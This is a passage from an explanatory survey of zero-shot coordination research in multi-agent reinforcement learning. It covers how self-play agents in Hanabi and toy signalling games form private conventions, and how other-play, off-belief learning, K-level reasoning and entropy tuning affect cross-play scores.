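An agent could be given the correct literal beliefs, calculated from hints and card counts alone, in the hope of preventing private codes. Foerster and colleagues' comparison agents had roughly this design. They were ordinary self-play networks that received literal beliefs in place of the raw hints. One version used a simple calculation that treated each card separately, and it scored 23.62. The other also accounted for how information about one card bears on the rest, and it scored 23.92.

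That is about three points more than literal play scored. Partial scoring added only a quarter of a point for BAD, so it probably explains little of the difference. The comparison agents had almost certainly developed conventions. Foerster and colleagues also report that all the best agents they studied used two colours to mean "play your newest card".

Giving an agent literal beliefs doesn't prevent this because it changes what the agent observes but not its rewards. In the cat-and-dog game, the literal probability of a cat is 0.5 whether the lamp is on or off. If Bob receives this number and also sees the lamp, he can ignore the number and still learn a code from the lamp. To prevent that, the number would have to replace his view of the lamp.

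Replacing the raw hint with the literal beliefs it produces doesn't prevent conventions in Hanabi, because red and yellow hints change those beliefs in different ways. The network can infer from the beliefs which hint its partner gave, and training can link the pattern left by a red hint to "play your newest card." Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent trained on grounded beliefs would still develop conventions and that the beliefs would lose their meaning. Their method, off-belief learning, instead changes the policy that is assumed during training to have produced past actions.

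### Broken symmetries and other arbitrary choices

The two lamp codes are mirror images, which Forkel and colleagues make precise using a *symmetry* of the game, a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. This symmetry swaps "cat" and "dog" everywhere, including in what Alice sees, what Bob sees behind the barrier and Bob's answers, but does not relabel the lamp. The game stays the same, but a policy that lights the lamp for cats becomes one that lights it for dogs.

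A policy breaks a symmetry if this kind of relabelling changes it. Hu and colleagues show in their paper on other-play that relabelling both players' policies in the same way cannot change their self-play score, because every course of the game keeps its probability and reward. The two lamp codes therefore score the same, and longer or better training would not push separate runs towards the same one.

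A policy that respects the symmetry has to light the lamp equally often for cats and dogs, so the lamp carries no information. The best such policy is to remove the barrier for 5 points. Compared with that policy, partners who break the symmetry in the same way score 5 points more, and partners who break it in opposite ways score 15 fewer.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. BAD breaks this symmetry by using red and yellow hints to mean "play your newest card". Two colours can be chosen from five in ten ways, so if each run chose its pair at random, two runs would pick the same pair one time in ten.

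The same process can also settle choices between codes that no symmetry relates. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where 51% of the pets are cats and lighting the lamp subtracts 0.1 points, exchanging the pets, the lamp's positions, or both changes the game. Lighting the lamp for dogs is now slightly better, averaging 9.951 points compared with 9.949 for cats. But if Alice starts by lighting it for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs, she will still tend to end up lighting it for cats. Once Bob has learned that code, switching on her own would lower her score by about 20 points a game, far more than the 0.002 points both would gain by switching together.

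Separate training runs can end in codes that differ in quality as well as in labels. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extended the urn model to any number of states and signals. With three pets and three signals, for example, training has a positive probability of ending in a perfect code, but also a positive probability of ending in a code where two pets share one signal and the third pet uses the other two. With the second code, the receiver is right only two thirds of the time.

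Hanabi has a similar choice between ranks and colours. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and a player has just drawn the red 3. The partner can point it out by naming its rank or its colour, and either hint can come to mean "play this card". Relabelling can't turn ranks into colours, because ranks have an order and the number of copies varies by rank. Agents trained with other-play, which randomly relabels the colours, mostly use ranks. Only one of the 12 runs in the original experiments ended up with a colour-based code.

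For *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues needed test partners that used colour hints. They gave agents a small extra reward for every colour hint during the first half of training and removed it for the second half. The agents continued to rely on colour hints without the reward. This is close to a direct test of the mechanism, because the researchers deliberately introduced an early bias and it determined the agents' final convention.

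Ordinary other-play agents averaged 22.81 points with a rank-based partner and 4.05 with a colour-based one. The choice between ranks and colours may not account for the whole difference, because the temporary reward also led to other arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues had to remove the record of the last action from the colour-based agents' observations to get consistent results.

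## What does other-play remove, and what does it miss?

Self-play favors neither of two mirror-image codes, so separate runs end up divided between them. Other-play changes the training so that agents gain nothing by using either code. Hu and colleagues introduce the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score its value, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

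Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, and chance decides which. Two agents from separate runs therefore match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The tenth lever pays slightly less, but there is only one like it, so both players can find it without having agreed on names for the levers. If each player pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks at random among the nine, the team expects

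0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

points. This is 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1, and no value in between beats 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game from 30 seeds. The self-play agents earned 1 point in training and failed to coordinate with each other afterwards, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 in both cases.

Successful self-play never chooses the 0.9 lever, the one strangers should pull, so an other-play agent paired with a self-play agent would earn nothing. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best reply to a population of self-play agents is to pick at random among the other nine levers. Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense only if the partner has trained by the same method, as zero-shot coordination assumes.

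### Playing with a relabelled partner

Other-play relies on the symmetries of the game. Formally, a symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations that satisfies three conditions for every state s, next state s′, joint action a and observation o:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

Here P gives the probability of the next state, R the reward, and O the probability of an observation. A symmetry also relabels policies. The policy φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(h) exactly as often as π takes action a after history h.

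Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

with every symmetry equally likely. In the lever game, the symmetries are the rearrangements of the nine equal levers. A policy of always pulling the fourth lever now meets a partner who pulls any of the nine, so it earns only 0.11 in training as well. The 0.9 lever keeps its place in every rearrangement and still earns 0.9.

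Only the second player's policy is relabelled in this formula, but the result is the same as if both players relabelled theirs independently. The proof takes two steps. First, relabelling both players with the same symmetry ψ never changes the score, so

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)),

where ψφ means applying φ and then ψ. Averaging over ψ as well as φ therefore leaves J_OP unchanged. Second, if ψ stays fixed while φ runs through all the symmetries, the combination ψφ also runs through all of them, once each. It is therefore a uniformly random symmetry χ that is independent of ψ, and

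J_OP(π) = average over ψ and χ of J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂)).

A policy's other-play score is the average score of two players who both use that policy, each with a random relabelling that they pick before the game and keep until the end. The best other-play policy is the one whose random mixture of relabelled versions scores highest when paired with itself.

The mixture also changes what an agent can infer from its partner's actions. In the cat-and-dog game, half of the relabelled Alices light the lamp for cats and half for dogs, so Bob can't infer the animal from a lit lamp. The partner is still a copy of the agent's network, but the agent doesn't observe which labels that copy is using.

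### Colour-blind codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues gave each player one of the 120 possible rearrangements of the five colours, drawn at random at the start of each training game. The player sees every card and hint through its own rearrangement. For example, when Alice's network hints "colour 5", this may stand for red, which Bob's network sees as "colour 2". The pairing changes in the next game, so Bob can't predict which number he will see when Alice hints colour 5, and the two players can no longer learn that this hint means "discard your first card".

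Other-play leaves the rest of the training unchanged, so it can be added to almost any self-play method. Hu and colleagues added it to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable, and again trained 12 agents of each kind.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
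| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play changed the self-play scores by no more than 0.04 points, which is within the margin of error. The agents evidently could score 24 without giving different colours different meanings. The SAD agents' colour-specific conventions were an accident of training.

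They still needed some conventions, because they score about three points higher than literal play. Those conventions can use the ranks, which rearranging the colours doesn't change.

Hu and colleagues found the other-play agent's habits easier to understand as well. It mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down the meaning of a rank hint that followed. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but a newcomer can follow it.

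The 20 board game club members who had averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent averaged 15.75 in one game each with the best agent trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. They lost all their lives in 45% of these games, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, to even out the luck of the draw. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three, which would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good (p = 0.004).

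Both agents had trained with the auxiliary task, so other-play is the most obvious reason for the difference. But the trial tested only one agent of each kind, and the self-play agent came from an earlier project. The result agrees with the later tests on stand-ins for human players, where other-play agents also did better than plain self-play agents. Still, the complaints in the 29-person study showed that people don't necessarily like playing with such agents.

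Other-play agents also do less well with partners from other training methods. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested one that averaged 23.90 with itself, 23.00 with other agents trained by the same method and 16.40 with a mixed pool of Hanabi programs. The last score was still the best of the eight agents chosen for trials with people. Weak partners explain some of the drop, because the pool included a program that moves at random. The pool also included several agents closely related to the other-play agent, which may have raised its score.

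### Conventions that survive relabelling

Without the auxiliary task, the other-play agents still lost 8.6 points in cross-play. The published averages imply that the worst of the 12 agents scored only about half a point with the other 11, and excluding that agent reduces the gap to 5.7 points. With the auxiliary task, even the worst agent averaged about 20 points.

Hu and colleagues decoded the hints of one of the failed agents, the worst partner of their best other-play agent. It used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours doesn't change this code, because it treats all five colours alike. The choice of the fifth card over the first is still arbitrary to a stranger. But the positions in a hand aren't interchangeable under the rules, because new cards always enter at the same end, so no symmetry of the game turns one choice into the other.

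Cooperation across seeds also depended on network design. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks learned different strategies and scored lower when paired. All of them trained on the same other-play objective, which suggests that the objective has several good solutions and that more complicated networks reach more of them.

### Several best policies

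Hu and colleagues argued that two designers who both use other-play cannot do better with any other method. Treutlein and colleagues found a flaw in this argument, which assumes other-play has only one best policy. They suggest the gap of over 8 points in Hanabi may arise because there are several best policies, rather than because training was imperfect.

Their counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the team gains 1 point if the players pull the same lever and loses 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first. The levers are interchangeable, so under other-play the players can only choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time.

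If the players match, they have both pulled the same lever, and that fact doesn't depend on labels. They can both pull it again or both switch to the other one. Either rule guarantees a second match, even if the levers are relabelled, because each player keeps the same labels for the whole game.

If the players don't match, they have no such reference point. Treutlein and colleagues use a version of other-play that also shuffles which player is which, so the players can't agree that the first should follow the second. They choose at random again and expect 0 from the second round. With either rule, the expected total is

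½ (1 + 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = ½.

If one player follows "repeat" and the other "switch", every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second:

½ (1 − 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = −½.

Of 320 training runs with other-play, 51% learned one rule for the second round and 49% learned the other. When Treutlein and colleagues paired agents from ten of these runs, the average score was −0.03, although 0.50 was possible. Other-play had prevented the agents from settling on a lever in advance, but they had settled on a second-round rule instead.

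The problem depends on the number of levers. With ten levers, "switch" no longer identifies a single lever, because nine others remain. Repeating is therefore the single best rule after a match.

### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaker to make the runs agree. Each designer trains several other-play policies, uses a neural network to give each one a number, and keeps the policy with the highest number. All designers share the same network, which has random weights and takes records of games played with the policy as input.

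The records mustn't depend on the names of the levers, so the program replaces each name with a number showing the order in which it first appeared. It records two pulls of the same lever as "0, 0" and a switch as "0, 1". When each designer had at least eight policies to choose from, the cross-play score rose to 0.50. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with a tie-breaker is optimal when designers share an algorithm but no labels.

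Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless regard their own solution as a sign that the problem was badly posed. The tie-breaker works only if the designers agree on a particular set of random weights. Of the 20 random networks they tried, only four favoured "repeat", which most people would probably find more natural. If designers can agree on something this arbitrary, they could just as well agree on a convention directly, such as which side of the road to drive on, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without such agreements. They are more sympathetic to a tie-breaker that follows a bias everyone already has, such as a preference for simple rules.

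In some games a tie-breaker can't help, because none of the best other-play policies is sensible. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a longer lever game in which the first player has an extra task in the last round. The task is unrelated to matching levers, but it makes the players distinguishable, so after a mismatch one can switch to the other's lever while the other stays put. Other-play learns to do this because it scores 2 points in total, but which player switches is arbitrary. The runs split into four incompatible groups and averaged 0.90 in cross-play. Players who repeated their choice after a match and chose at random after a mismatch would average 1.5 with anyone who did the same. Other-play doesn't learn this policy, because it scores less than 2 in training.

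Treutlein and colleagues propose letting designers share only the general idea of an algorithm, and no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

Wolski and colleagues have since tested part of this proposal in the game Yokai. They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the type of network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They dropped the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. Among the rest, cross-play was about as good between versions as within them. Differences in code therefore don't seem to add a new source of failure, at least among versions that learn the game. But one team wrote all 22 versions, and independent engineers might interpret the same idea in more varied ways.

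### Symmetries that nobody listed

Other-play protects only against the relabellings that its designers supply, and they can easily overlook some. In one kitchen in the newer version of Overcooked, only one cook can see the recipe. Gessler and colleagues applied other-play there by swapping the two possible ingredients, and their agents scored 47 in cross-play. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, kept the same swap but replaced each cook's fixed map of the kitchen with a view centred on the cook, and the score rose to 117. They found that with the fixed map, agents had also formed conventions about particular places in the kitchen, which swapping the ingredients does not prevent.

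However, much of the improvement may come from the centred view rather than from other-play. Plain self-play agents with the centred view scored 104 in cross-play, and the margins of error overlap. A centred view also makes it easier for an agent to apply what it learned in one part of the kitchen to another, so it may help with unfamiliar positions as well as with conventions.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) lets agents discover the relabellings themselves and loosens the definition of a symmetry. A relabelling may change the game, as long as it turns every best self-play policy into one that is equally good. Suppose two players earn a point immediately if both choose A, or one step later if both choose B. Swapping A and B changes the game, so ordinary other-play would not consider it. But "always A" and "always B" earn the same total in self-play and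 fail when paired, which is the kind of clash that other-play should prevent.

To find such relabellings in Hanabi, each simulated designer trains six self-play agents and freezes them. It then picks two actions at random and swaps them wherever the agents use them. This may swap a colour hint with a rank hint, which no symmetry of the rules would allow. A second network learns to alter what the agents observe until the team scores well again. If it succeeds, the swap and the altered observations together translate one good code into another. The designer tries 64 swaps, keeps the 11 translations that best preserve the score, and trains new agents with other-play, using these translations instead of the 120 colour rearrangements.

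| Relabellings used in training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| All 120 colour rearrangements | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| 11 learned translations | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Muglich and colleagues trained five agents of each kind, using a different learning method from SAD. Colour rearrangements recovered less than a quarter of the loss in cross-play, while the learned translations recovered most of it. Most of the incompatibility between these agents therefore seems to have come from private choices other than what each colour meant. Self-play scores again hardly changed, so the agents didn't need these other choices to play well with themselves either. However, the translations are imperfect, so they may also have helped by exposing the agents to more varied play.

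The same method gave a much weaker result in Overcooked. In the one kitchen that Muglich and colleagues tested, average cross-play rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents became much worse at playing with their own copies.

Muglich and colleagues also concede that their method fails in the two-round game with two levers. A translation exchanges actions and observations in the same way throughout a game, so it can't turn "repeat" into "switch". The problem disappears with three levers, because players who match can repeat, and players who don't can both move to the lever neither has pulled.

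### When nothing is left to agree on

The lever game has a tenth lever that everyone can find, but some games have no such option. Benintendi and colleagues built one in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Self-play agents always succeed with their own copies but match strangers only by chance, one time in five. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions of the cards separately for each player, which rules out habits such as "always green" or "always the leftmost". No card then stands out, so agents trained with other-play match only by chance, even with their own copies.

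People in this situation would watch each other's eyes. Benintendi and colleagues gave their agents something similar by showing each one which parts of the scene its partner's network was weighting most heavily. They also trained each agent to direct its own attention to the cards its partner would attend to next. These agents matched in 87% of games with their own copies and 82% with strangers. They had a channel that agents trained with other-play alone lacked, so we can't conclude much from the comparison about which training method is better. But when the researchers kept the channel and removed other-play, the agents again succeeded every time with their own copies and matched strangers only by chance.

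## Can an agent be trained to read nothing into its partner's choices?

Other-play still allows any code that works after relabelling, such as "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card". Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the beliefs that make such codes work. During training, the agent interprets every past move as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen it. If π₀ moves at random, the agent infers nothing from a partner's choice of hint beyond the hint's literal content, such as which cards are red.

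Off-belief learning assumes that all future moves will come from π₁, the policy that the agent is learning, because a partner that kept moving at random would ignore whatever the agent told it.

### One policy for the past and another for the future

The value of a position, as one player sees it, combines the two assumptions:

V(h; π₀→π₁) = Σ P(τ | h, π₀) × V(τ; π₁).

Here h is everything the player has seen and done. Each τ is a full course of the game so far, including the hidden cards, and the sum runs over every τ that fits h. P(τ | h, π₀) is the probability of τ given h if everyone had played π₀ up to now. V(τ; π₁) is the average reward still to come if everyone plays π₁ from now on. Hu and colleagues call the result a counterfactual value because nobody in the game actually played π₀.

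The agent gives each possible action a value Q(h, a) in the same way, and chooses an action with probability

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(h, a) / T).

The temperature, T, sets how strongly the agent favours the better actions. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and if several tie exactly for best, it picks among them with equal probability.

A random π₀ leaves only grounded information in the player's beliefs. The belief formula weighs each possible hand by how likely the partner was to make the observed moves, and by whether the rules would then have revealed what the player saw. A partner who ignores its private information makes each move with the same probability whatever the hidden cards are, so these probabilities cancel and only what the rules revealed remains. This holds even if some moves are more likely than others. A π₀ that usually hinted red, regardless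 of the cards, would lead to the same beliefs and the same π₁.

Fukushima and colleagues point out that the cancellation isn't quite exact in Hanabi. A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the receiver's hand, and even a random hint is weak evidence about the rest of that hand. Suppose a random partner can make ten plays or discards. If the receiver's hand contains all five colours and all five ranks, there are also ten legal hints, and the partner gives each with probability 1/20. If the hand has only two colours and two ranks, there are four legal hints, and the probability of each is 1/14.

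### Why separate runs should agree

In self-play, the meaning of a lit lamp depends on when Alice lights it, and when she should light it depends on how Bob interprets it. Two opposite codes therefore work equally well. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by fixing the meaning of past moves in advance.

The proof of uniqueness works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn there are no future moves, so the values depend only on the rules and on beliefs fixed by π₀, and these determine π₁ for that turn. On the turn before, the beliefs are also fixed and the only future move is now known, so π₁ is determined there too, and so on back to the first turn. A given π₀ and temperature therefore produce exactly one π₁, whatever the network's initial weights, so agents from separate runs should score as well together as with their own copies.

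In the cat-and-dog game, Bob is trained to assume that Alice acts randomly. A random Alice would light the lamp equally often for both pets, so Bob learns nothing from it and stops, for a reward of 0.5. Alice therefore does best to remove the barrier, despite the penalty of 5, because Bob will name a pet he can see. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs this way, and the agents earned +5 both with their own partners and with partners from other pairs.

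The agent's assumption about the past is false, since its partner was playing π₁ all along. Hu and colleagues prove that π₁ is still no worse than π₀, the policy it started from, apart from an error that vanishes as the temperature goes to zero. They replace π₀ with π₁ one turn at a time, starting with the last. At each replacement, π₀ made all the earlier moves and π₁ will make all the later ones, so the agent's assumptions are correct and the change can't lower the score.

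Off-belief learning is guaranteed to reach a single answer only if players take turns. If two players move at once and score 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can end in either solution.

Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in order, with the first player's move hidden from the second. The second player then assumes that the first moved at random. This restores a single answer, but it may be a poor one. In the matching game, neither option looks better to the second player, so both players choose at random and match half the time.

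In the ten-lever game, the same calculation gives a worse result than other-play. Against a random first player, each of the nine better levers is worth 0.1 to the second player, and the odd one is worth 0.09. The second player therefore picks among the nine, the first player anticipates this and does the same, and the team earns 0.11, compared with the 0.9 that other-play earned by finding the odd lever.

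### Imagined hands

Working backwards through every possible history is impossible in Hanabi. A simple alternative would be to play π₀ up to some turn and π₁ from then on, but random players almost never reach the positions that good players do. Hu and colleagues instead let π₁ play the whole training game and correct its beliefs on every turn:

1. The agent reaches its turn and chooses an action.
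2. A second network, the belief model, draws a possible hand for the agent. It has learned from games played by π₀ which hands tend to go with which histories.
3. The program makes a copy of the game with this imagined hand and carries out the action there.
4. The partner responds in the copy, using the current π₁.
5. The program adds the rewards from these two moves to the estimated value of the agent's next turn, and moves Q(h, a) towards the total. The real game then continues with the real cards.

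The copy, called a fictitious transition, removes the reward for learning private codes. Suppose a partner has begun to hint red whenever the agent's fifth card is playable. In the real game, playing that card after a red hint would work. In the copy, the fifth card is redrawn from the hands that fit the literal hints, so it is playable no more often than those hints imply.

The method needs a simulator that can restart the game from an invented state. Such a simulator is easy to build for a card game but may be hard to build for other tasks.

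### Scores in Hanabi

The policy trained on random play is called level 1. Hu and colleagues then trained a new belief model on level 1's games and repeated the procedure with level 1 as π₀ to get level 2. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. The team continued to level 4, with five separate runs at each level.

The table also shows scores with agents that were not trained by the method. The clone is a network trained to imitate people in 240,954 two-player games from Board Game Arena. The rank and colour partners are the other-play agents that signal playable cards mainly by rank or by colour.

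| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the clone | With the rank partner | With the colour partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |

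Level 1 scores almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. It also behaves as a literal player should. For more than 60% of the cards it plays, both colour and rank are known. For about another 28%, only the rank is known, and the ones Hu and colleagues inspected were safe whatever their colour, like a 1 at the start of the game. Level 1 gives so many hints that the team often runs short of hint tokens, so late in the game it sometimes plays a card whose colour and rank are both unknown, unless the team has only one life left.

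Level 1 needs no conventions, yet it scores only 13.56 with the clone, which averages 21.01 with its own copies. Literal play by one partner doesn't prevent misunderstandings, because the level-1 agent ignores whatever the clone implies, and the clone may take a plain factual hint as an instruction to play a card. The clone is also a pure imitation of human play, and such networks are fragile in positions their examples don't cover. That could be why level 4 scores only 16.76 with the clone but 21.04 with the more robust human stand-ins of Dizdarević and colleagues.

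People also seem to like these agents. Siu and colleagues had 241 people play four games with each of two partners and rate both. Levels 1, 2 and 4 earned some of the highest teamwork ratings, above the other-play agent and programs with hand-written rules. Level 4 had averaged 13.54 with their mixed pool of Hanabi programs, against 16.40 for the other-play agent, so scores with that pool were a poor predictor of people's preferences.

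### What literal play costs

Level 4 scores 3.18 points more than level 1 in self-play. This difference is a rough estimate of how many points agents lose by playing without conventions, and it is close to the three points suggested by comparing different training methods. In three-player Hanabi, the difference is 2.86 points.

One reason for caution is that level 1 only approximates literal play. Its belief model learns from the games of random players, who score close to zero, but has to draw hands in the much longer games of a player who scores about 21. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Cui, Hu and colleagues, in *Off-Team Learning*, made the problem worse by giving teams two lives instead of three and removing a check that rejects impossible hands. The belief model then produced a possible hand on only 83% of turns.

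The remedy is to train the belief model on positions that the stronger policy reaches, while still assuming that the weaker policy made the moves. The model builds each turn's belief from the previous turn's. The share of its predicted hands that were possible rose to over 99.5%, and level 1's cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

In the ordinary game, where the check catches most errors, Cui and colleagues improved level 1 only from 21.50 to 21.61 by training both the belief model and the policy on more varied games. Level 5 rose from 23.99 to 24.30. By these figures, literal play loses 2.69 points instead of 3.18. Even their uncorrected level 1 scored 0.65 points more in cross-play than the original, so differences between implementations can shift scores by a sizeable fraction of that loss.

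The higher levels may also have benefited from more training. Hu and colleagues started each of them from the weights of the level below, so level 4 had far more total training than level 1.

A deeper problem is that level 1 ignores not only conventions but also conclusions that a player could reach about any sensible partner. If a partner can see your hand and has said nothing about your newest card, the card is probably not urgent to play. A level 1 agent doesn't draw that conclusion. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that when it plays its newest card without a hint about it, the play fails about 14 percentage points more often than the literal odds predict. These are only 2% of its plays, but they show how an agent can lose points by ignoring its partner's silence.

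Scores rise by 3.18 points from level 1 to level 4, and 2.49 of those points come between levels 1 and 2. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner gives useful facts and avoids wasteful moves, which is much less specific than a code such as "a red hint means play your second card". The 3.18 points are therefore closer to what an agent loses by ignoring its partner's reasons than to what it would lose by ignoring only arbitrary conventions. The second loss is probably smaller.

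### Conventions that separate runs share

The higher levels do acquire conventions. Hu and colleagues traced them to the order in which level 1 gives its hints. To get its partner to play a card, level 1 may name the colour first or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card that the hints' literal content shows to be playable. The order has no hidden meaning at level 1. But it depends on the cards, so it carries information about them, and the next belief model learns to use that information.

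Suppose no cards have been played. A partner who is told about a 1 can safely play it at once, so if a level-1 player names a colour instead, the partner may well have no 1s. A level-2 agent can infer this, and can choose its own hints knowing how level 1 would choose. A level-3 agent in turn interprets the level-2 agent's choices.

By level 5, conventions account for much of the play. Fukushima and colleagues' convention gap, the difference between predicted and actual failures, rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Fukushima and Puphal also report that the share of plays made straight after a colour hint about the played card rises from 18% at level 1 to 40% at level 5. This increase probably explains why scores with the colour partner rise at every level, while scores with the rank partner fall after level 2.

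These habits are still conventions, because others would have worked as well. Agents that rely on rank hints, for example, also score about 24 in self-play. But the habits aren't private, because every run starts from the same random policy and takes the same steps, so separate runs should reach the same conventions. At level 4 the cross-play gap is only 0.34 points. This was the best cross-play result in Hanabi when it was published, though Forkel and colleagues have since beaten it with a form of ordinary self-play.

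In practice, the agreement weakens at higher levels. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is 0.07 points at level 1 and grows with each level. In Cui and colleagues' version without corrections, cross-play peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and then declined, while the corrected version kept improving through level 5.

The higher levels also diverged in the cat-and-dog game, although in theory they should all remove the barrier, because a level-1 Alice rarely uses the lamp and favours neither pet when she does. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations so rare that noise in the estimates grows from one level to the next. If the few examples of a lit lamp in the data happen to involve mostly cats, level 2 can start a private code from that coincidence, much as self-play does.

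### Relying on its own future play

Off-belief learning stops an agent from using its own policy to interpret past actions, but the agent still uses that policy to predict future ones. The term V(τ; π₁) is a forecast of how both players will behave, and training calculates it by having the agent's own network play the partner's role. When Alice gives up points to remove the barrier, she relies on Bob to name the pet he sees. If Bob answered at random, she would lose nearly 5 points on average by removing it.

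K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also builds a sequence of policies starting from random play, but without this forecast. Each level learns the best reply to the level below, assuming that its partner has played at that level so far and will continue to do so. In a related scheme, the cognitive hierarchy, each level replies to a mixture of all the levels below.

Both methods start with an agent that assumes its partner acts randomly throughout the game. In the cat-and-dog game, an Alice trained this way gains nothing by showing Bob the pet, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. The higher-level agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment never learned to remove the barrier to show Bob the pet. They went straight to signalling the pet with the lamp, which earned +10 or −10 depending on which agents were paired.

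Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that level 1 of this ladder scores about 4 with copies of itself. Off-belief learning's level 1 scores 20.92. Both learn to read past moves literally, and they differ mainly in what they expect their partner to do next. In off-belief learning, the agent expects its partner to follow the agent's own policy. Most of the value of literal play therefore depends on expecting a competent partner who will use the plain facts it is given.

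K-level reasoning can also produce private codes at higher levels. When Cui and colleagues trained one level at a time, the level-5 agents scored an average of 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their training partners and in about 20% with the others.

Training all the levels at once nearly removed the difference, with scores of 23.47 and 23.16. Each level then trained with a partner that kept changing, which exposed it to more positions but also made the partner's moves harder to interpret. A network trained to guess hidden cards from a level-1 partner's moves did worse when the moves came from many stages of that partner's training. The improvement could therefore come from seeing more positions, from weaker conventions, or from both. Adding an agent that trained with every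 level at once brought the cross-play score to 23.29 and the score with the clone to 16.59. These results are close to those of off-belief learning, and the method does not require restarting the game from invented states.

Agents trained by off-belief learning can safely forecast that their partners will play π₁ when paired with each other, because they all share π₁. With other partners, the forecast can be wrong. A level-1 agent expects its partner to take hints literally, and loses points if the partner treats them as instructions. An agent can therefore have no private codes and still depend on its partner behaving as it would.

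At higher levels, the agent also interprets its partner's past moves by a rule closer to its own policy. A level-4 agent treats its partner as a level-3 player, although in self-play the partner is at level 4. If further levels eventually stopped changing the policy, π₀ and π₁ would be the same, and the agent would interpret its partner's moves by its own policy, as a self-play agent does. Hu and colleagues prove that in that case no player could gain by changing only its own policy, again apart from an error that goes to zero as the temperature does.

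## Does self-play have to end in incompatible conventions?

Other-play and off-belief learning redesign self-play so that agents from separate runs can work together. In Hanabi, ordinary self-play can match them with a change to a single number. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that makes an action more likely when it leads to a better result than expected. The method also gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which stops it from settling too early on the first thing that works.

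The bonus grows with the *entropy* of the agent's choice, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The *entropy coefficient*, α, sets the weight of the bonus relative to the reward. Earlier work on Overcooked used values between 0.005 and 0.1 and chose them with little regard for cross-play.

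| Players | SP at α = 0.01 | XP at α = 0.01 | SP at higher α | XP at higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. In cross-play, each player was an agent from a different run. The lower coefficient scores slightly better in self-play for every number of players, so anyone who looked only at self-play would prefer it. But with four players, it scores almost 24 points lower than the higher coefficient in cross-play.

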